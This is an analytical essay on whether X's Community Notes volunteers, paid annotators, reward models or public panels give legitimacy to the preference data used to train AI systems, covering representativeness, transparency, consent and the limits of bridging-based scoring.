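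People may also trust a decision more when they can see how others voted. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) compared several versions of a group decision process and found that trust was lowest when participants could neither express their views nor see the votes. Their willingness to accept a result depended less on agreeing with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. This is in tension with Pan and colleagues' finding that agreement matters most, although Pan's participants saw only a short description of each process. X publishes its ratings as data files, but few readers of a note will open them.

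Studies outside the United States mostly concern who should control AI once it exists. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) had 14,239 people in seven countries choose between hypothetical proposals for regulation. Respondents overall preferred government authority to company self-regulation, but by only about three percentage points. The preference appeared in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly favoured companies. An American preference for taking decisions away from a technology company may therefore not hold in every country where people read AI-written notes.

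The preference for experts may not be universal either. In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented 978 people in China with a fictional welfare decision that involved AI. Participants considered it more legitimate for those responsible to answer to citizens than to experts or political leaders. The contrast with the American results may reflect the role as much as the country, because demanding an explanation for a decision requires less expertise than making it. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats*, which reports three more experiments in China, found that accountability mattered most to participants when an AI's decision left people worse off. When the outcome was good, participants cared more about whether the AI was effective.

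Visible mistakes can also cancel the benefit of good raters. Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a prototype AI classifier and varied how well its training data had been labelled. Good labelling made the data seem more credible and increased trust in the AI, but not when the AI's results were racially biased. People whose language or community had few raters in the pool are the most likely to notice such failures in AI-written notes, and telling them how many volunteers took part may do little to increase their trust.

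## Volunteers, hired annotators and reward models as sources of legitimacy

Surveys can show whether people accept a decision-maker, but not whether they have good reasons to. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) helps with the second question by distinguishing how well an AI system works from what gives someone the right to set its goals. Its example is social media, which became more useful while the public increasingly asked why a few companies should control what people see. Likewise, even if an AI wrote accurate notes that both sides liked, people could still fairly ask why these volunteers and this company should decide what counts as helpful.

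Whether volunteer raters make an AI training signal more legitimate depends partly on the alternatives to using them. A developer can hire people to judge AI outputs, use an existing reward model, or recruit a panel meant to reflect the public.

### Forty contractors and their instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors. OpenAI found them through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. The company chose them partly for how well they recognised sensitive requests and how often they agreed with its researchers on a test task.

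The researchers also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told the contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which they suspect is partly why InstructGPT hedged even on simple questions. The researchers acknowledge that the contractors' preferences were therefore partly OpenAI's own. The requests came from OpenAI's customers, who weren't typical of the people AI affects either. Most had joined from a waiting list that began with the company's employees.

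The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When people choose between two answers, the chance that two randomly picked annotators agree is:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If annotators split in the same proportion on every comparison, 73% agreement would mean that about 84% of them preferred the more popular answer. OpenAI usually paid for only one judgement per comparison, so roughly one label in six would record the minority's preference, and nobody could tell which ones. Bridging needs ratings of the same answer from several people, so it can't work on such data.

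### What developers have disclosed since

Developers have not become much more open about this work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. New indicators and the addition of Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. One indicator covers the instructions a company gives to the people who produce its training data, and training data was among the subjects on which the companies were least open.

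Only seven of the companies filed their own reports, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The index team compiled the rest, including those for Anthropic and xAI. xAI, which makes Grok, tied for the lowest transparency score, 14 out of 100. X's public rating files are therefore far more open than the Grok models trained on them. The scores apply to models such as o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, so they describe the companies' practice in 2025.

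Meta's researchers showed how much a developer can disclose. With *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), they released 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They completed a training phase and attention tests, and people checked their written explanations. An earlier public dataset from Anthropic has 169,352 comparisons by 115 people, nearly 1,500 each on average, and doesn't record who made which choice. X's files do link each rating to a rater. Meta released its dataset for research, so it doesn't show who judged the answers behind Meta's own products.

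Trained and paid annotators may also judge better than volunteers. A developer can pay them to open every link and keep recruiting until it has enough older people or enough speakers of Hindi. X can't require its volunteers to open links, or require people from particular groups to volunteer. But quotas cover only the traits the developer thinks to include. Meta's researchers balanced a subset of 2,215 annotators by age, gender and ethnicity, but avoided calling it representative because they hadn't also matched education and region.

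### Whose preferences reward models reproduce

A developer that doesn't want to pay for new judgements can use an existing reward model. To find out whose opinions such models favour, Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven publicly available ones 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer, and Yang converted the scores into shares:

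share of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all answers

Yang then measured how close these shares were to the real answers of 60 demographic groups. The models tended to match the same groups. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67, and 0.91 for income groups alone. The closest matches were with people from the American South who had less formal education, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. Prompting a model to take a group's perspective didn't correct the imbalance.

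The rankings need some caution, because the shares depend on how widely a model spreads its scores. Suppose a question has two answers, which a model scores at 0.2 and 0. The shares are then 55% and 45%. With two answers, Yang's measure of closeness is 1 minus the gap between the model's share and the group's share for the same answer. Multiplying both scores by ten leaves the model's preference the same but changes the result:

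| | Original scores | Scores multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|
| Model's share for the first answer | 55% | 88% |
| Closeness to a group that splits 60–40 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Closeness to a group that splits 90–10 | 0.65 | 0.98 |

A model with weak preferences will therefore seem to represent groups whose members disagree with each other. This may partly explain why people with more extreme political views ranked low.

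*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested for bias by keeping an answer the same and changing only the race or gender in the prompt. Skywork-Reward-V2, a current reward model, systematically scored the answer higher for the white or male version of the prompt.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces some of reward models' biases to the language models they are usually built from. Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured different values from those built on Google's Gemma, and the difference persisted when the researchers trained both kinds on the same preference data. The people who supply the ratings therefore don't fully determine what a reward model rewards. An AI trained on volunteers' ratings, such as X's own note writer, which started as Grok, probably also keeps some of the values it had before.

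### Panels that are meant to reflect the public

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and asked them to rank possible answers to requests on which people's values differ. To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, OpenAI had one of its own models apply the rules to the same answers. People agreed with that model about 80% of the time on average. Most of the disagreement was about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

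The 80% figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the rules. The panel also wasn't a representative sample, since about a third of its members lived in the United States and all of them had to read English.

The participants also had limited power. OpenAI chose the requests and the possible answers, turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and decided internally which to adopt. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI lists this as a limitation and adds that a process with so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy.

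The company later released the roughly 15,000 criteria that participants had written or rated for judging answers to 986 requests. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) also produced a shorter version with up to four criteria per request, favouring those that had high average ratings and didn't conflict with each other. They warn that the result often reflects the dominant views in the pool.

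In an invented example, participants rate each criterion from −10 to 10. If 80% of them give one criterion 8 and the rest give it −10, it averages 4.4. A criterion that everyone rates at 4 averages 4.0. Averaging ranks the first criterion higher, although a fifth of the participants strongly oppose it, while a bridging rule would favour the second.

One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Senegal's official language is French, so a panel of English readers probably included few people, if any, who had lived in a polygynous household there. Even a panel with members from many countries can lack the people a particular question is about.

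Zhang and colleagues' survey comes closer to a representative benchmark. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people to match the populations of the same five countries by age, gender, education and region. Participants chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. When 21 leading language models answered the same requests in English, the values in their answers matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. The models nearly always gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression, while many participants preferred more traditional answers or ones that put more weight on security.

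Even a perfectly representative panel can choose only from the answers it sees. When a model wrote four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Community Notes has an advantage because contributors who have earned the right to write notes can add their own if they dislike every proposed one. That advantage shrinks if AI systems write most of the notes and people stop adding theirs.

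### The sources side by side

| | Volunteers on X | InstructGPT's contractors | Existing reward model | OpenAI's 2025 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the judges? | People apply, then X admits and filters them | OpenAI | The developer who chose the training data | OpenAI |
| What do outsiders know about them? | Rating histories but no personal traits | Hiring process and group demographics | Often little about the original annotators | Group demographics |
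| Who sets the task? | X | OpenAI's researchers | The model's developer | OpenAI |
| Can outsiders check the result? | Partly, with public code and ratings | Mainly through OpenAI's own account | Yes, if the model is public | Partly, with the released data |
| Who can object? | Contributors, one note at a time | Contractors, by asking the researchers | Nobody has a formal route | The public can criticise the Model Spec |

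X and OpenAI have both selected raters for agreement. InstructGPT's contractors had to agree with OpenAI's researchers, while X's raters have to agree with the eventual verdicts. X's method gives the company less control over any single verdict, but both methods tend to remove people who often disagree.

Volunteers also work under some instructions. X writes their guide, designs the rating form, chooses the reasons they can tick, such as "Incorrect information", and sets the score a note needs for publication. But unlike hired annotators, volunteers have no employer who can stop paying them for giving the wrong answer, so they are freer to reject notes that the company might like.

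None of these arrangements gives the public a formal way to challenge the reward signal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Spec as a public reference point that people can criticise and help improve. Miller and colleagues released the prompts and much of the code for X's note writer, but describe the training of its custom Grok model only in general terms. A user can object to a published rule more easily than to a preference that a model has learned from millions of ratings.

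### How far the arguments for volunteers go

Li and colleagues argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, not who drafts them. They contrast this diverse community with the small group of labellers behind a typical reward model. Open entry is an advantage of Community Notes, because someone who thinks X's rater pool is biased can apply to join it. People who thought InstructGPT's 40 contractors were biased had no such option. Open entry helps less if the person has no account on X or no time to rate notes.

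Agreement between opposing sides comes from the scoring rule, so it is a weaker argument for volunteers than it seems. A developer could apply the same rule to paid annotators if enough of them judged the same items. Most preference datasets don't allow this, but in Meta's dataset at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. At Meta's rates, and assuming three minutes per rating, 37 ratings of one note would cost between $52 and $167, and rating a thousand notes this way would cost between $52,000 and $167,000. A large AI company could easily afford that as a check on its volunteers.

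Requiring agreement can also keep accurate notes from appearing. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a false rumour that one challenger had received none of 24,000 votes. One post about it got 4.6 million views. People and AI systems proposed more than 50 notes to correct the claim, but X published none of them, though not for lack of ratings.

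If X withholds notes that one side rejects, as a defender of bridging could argue it should, the volunteers' verdicts show which corrections both sides accept rather than which claims are true. The difference matters more once an AI learns from the verdicts, because cases like this one train X's model for choosing posts to avoid election rumours even when the proposed notes are right.

### Checking the results after the data release shrank

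Public code and data have been the clearest advantage of X's system over a hired pool. R Street could compare AI notes with human ones without relying on X's own analysis, and Andreou and Sirivianos could refit the scoring model to the full rating record. The much smaller release that followed in July 2026 weakens this advantage:

| After the same filtering | 14 June 2026 | 5 July 2026 | Change |
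|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 212.9 million | 55.7 million | −74% |
| Notes | 2,335,000 | 718,000 | −69% |
| Raters | 1,068,000 | 531,000 | −50% |

Andreou and Sirivianos don't explain the change, and their filter may exaggerate it. If a rater had 12 ratings and the new release left out three of them, the rater would fall below the minimum of ten, and the filter would discard the other nine as well.

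The loss still makes independent checking harder, because nobody can repeat the full analysis of the June ratings. Andreou and Sirivianos had compared models with up to two viewpoint factors on the June data, but the file disappeared before they finished the three-factor version, so they had to run the complete comparison on the smaller release.

Such losses matter most for small groups. If the number of Greek notes fell in the same proportion as the total, about 590 would remain, 46 of them published. With so few, researchers would struggle to tell whether Greek notes go unpublished because they get too few ratings or for some other reason.

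Mohammadi and colleagues released a curated dataset covering the programme's first four years, all before X admitted AI writers. *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, a public tracker, cautions that X shares its data after a delay and sometimes inconsistently.

At present, only X can know which ratings its AI note writer learned from. The company could fix much of this problem by keeping a dated copy of every data release online. If it also stated which releases it used to train each version of the note writer, outsiders could look for groups missing from the training data.

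### Volunteers, lotteries and the people affected

Political theorists have long debated whether people who choose to take part can speak for those who don't. When people select themselves, those with more time or stronger feelings are overrepresented. James Fishkin, who developed deliberative polling, argues for random selection. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of the public receives balanced information, questions experts and discusses an issue before giving its opinion. Everyone has the same chance of being invited, and the organisers can compare those who attend with the wider population.

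Hélène Landemore also favours assemblies chosen by lottery, but she sees democratic value in bodies that anyone may join. A lottery gives people an equal chance of being chosen but turns away nearly everyone who wants to contribute. Community Notes falls between these models because its lottery draws only from people who have applied. It lacks the equal chances of a random sample and the full openness of a public meeting.

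Nobody outside the company authorised X's volunteers to train an AI, but the same is true of InstructGPT's contractors and OpenAI's panel. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects (2025)* examines when this matters. Suppose someone asks an AI to use gendered language in an email and it refuses because its training forbids it. The user then has to live with other people's values. To show that this justifies democratic control instead of control by experts, one has to establish that:

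- an AI's restrictions can coerce people
- such coercion would be unjustified
- a democratic process could justify it
- a process led by experts could not prevent the wrong

The third condition is the hardest for the volunteer pool to meet. A large group can still be undemocratic, especially if many of the people who must live with its decisions had no realistic chance to join. The paper also treats the organisation that sets the restrictions as the coercer and the AI as its tool. By that reasoning, X can't hand responsibility to its volunteers, because X decides whether and how to train on their ratings.

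Many theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For a note about a factory closure, that would include the person who wrote the post, its readers and the factory's workers. For a general AI assistant, it would include almost everyone. No rater pool can satisfy this principle, but it is still useful for comparing pools. Workers who feel left out can apply to join Community Notes, but would have to wait for OpenAI to invite them to a panel.

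A fair process can also produce bad rules. *Position (2026)* points out that majorities have often supported discrimination, and argues that explicit principles can be easier to challenge than preferences hidden in training data. It adds that an AI supposedly aligned with people's overall preferences reflects whichever people the annotation budget reached. An AI trained on volunteers' ratings instead reflects the people who had spare time to give them.

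### Whether the raters agreed to train an AI

Hired annotators usually know that they are training an AI. Many volunteers on X signed up to decide which notes appear, not to train a commercial model. X admitted its first AI writer in September 2025, and judging by Nudo and colleagues' count, most of the ratings in the June 2026 release come from before AI became a major writer of notes.

X's terms may permit this use, but permission in a long legal document is weak evidence that the volunteers understood and wanted it. They are also unpaid. So are Wikipedia's volunteers, but its licence lets anyone reuse their work, including for profit, while only X's owner may train a model like Grok on the ratings.

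The volunteers get something in return for their ratings. The AI's notes appear on the platform they wanted to improve, and X has released much of the AI writer's code. That may be a fair exchange as long as the ratings serve Community Notes, but it is harder to defend if X uses them to improve products the volunteers never meant to support.

X could ask contributors whether it may train on their ratings and leave out the ratings of those who refuse. This would respect their wishes, but it could make the training data less representative. If people who distrust AI refuse more often, the AI note writer will learn less about what they find helpful. X could limit this problem by letting contributors allow training for Community Notes but not for Grok in general.

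### From helpful notes to a general assistant

Volunteers have the strongest claim to authority over the question they answer, which is whether a particular note helps people understand a particular post. They can read both before they decide. Even when an AI wrote the note, X doesn't show it to everyone until raters approve it, so they have a chance to catch errors left by the AI's training.

A general assistant has no such check, because no volunteer approves its answers before users see them. If a developer trained an assistant on note ratings, the volunteers would influence millions of private conversations without being able to see or correct the results. Miller and colleagues describe much narrower uses, all concerning Community Notes.

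The ratings also contain little information about many of the choices an assistant has to make, such as when to refuse a request, whether to write erotica, or how to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent. Being good at spotting an old video gives a rater no special authority to settle these questions. OpenAI's panel could address such questions because the company asked about them.

Bridging may be the wrong rule for some of an assistant's answers. Everyone who sees a post sees the same note, so it makes sense to look for one that both sides accept, but an assistant can answer each person differently. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular answer. A bridging score would probably favour an answer that neither group minds, even though the assistant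 could give each person the kind they prefer.

Other requests affect people outside the conversation. In one of OpenAI's examples, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The assistant can't simply follow the manager's preferences, because the women who apply for the job would bear the consequences. Such cases need a shared rule, and agreement across opposing groups could help justify it. But a developer would have to ask people, including women who might be turned down for such jobs, whether they agree with the rule, because ratings of fact-checking notes don't measure that.
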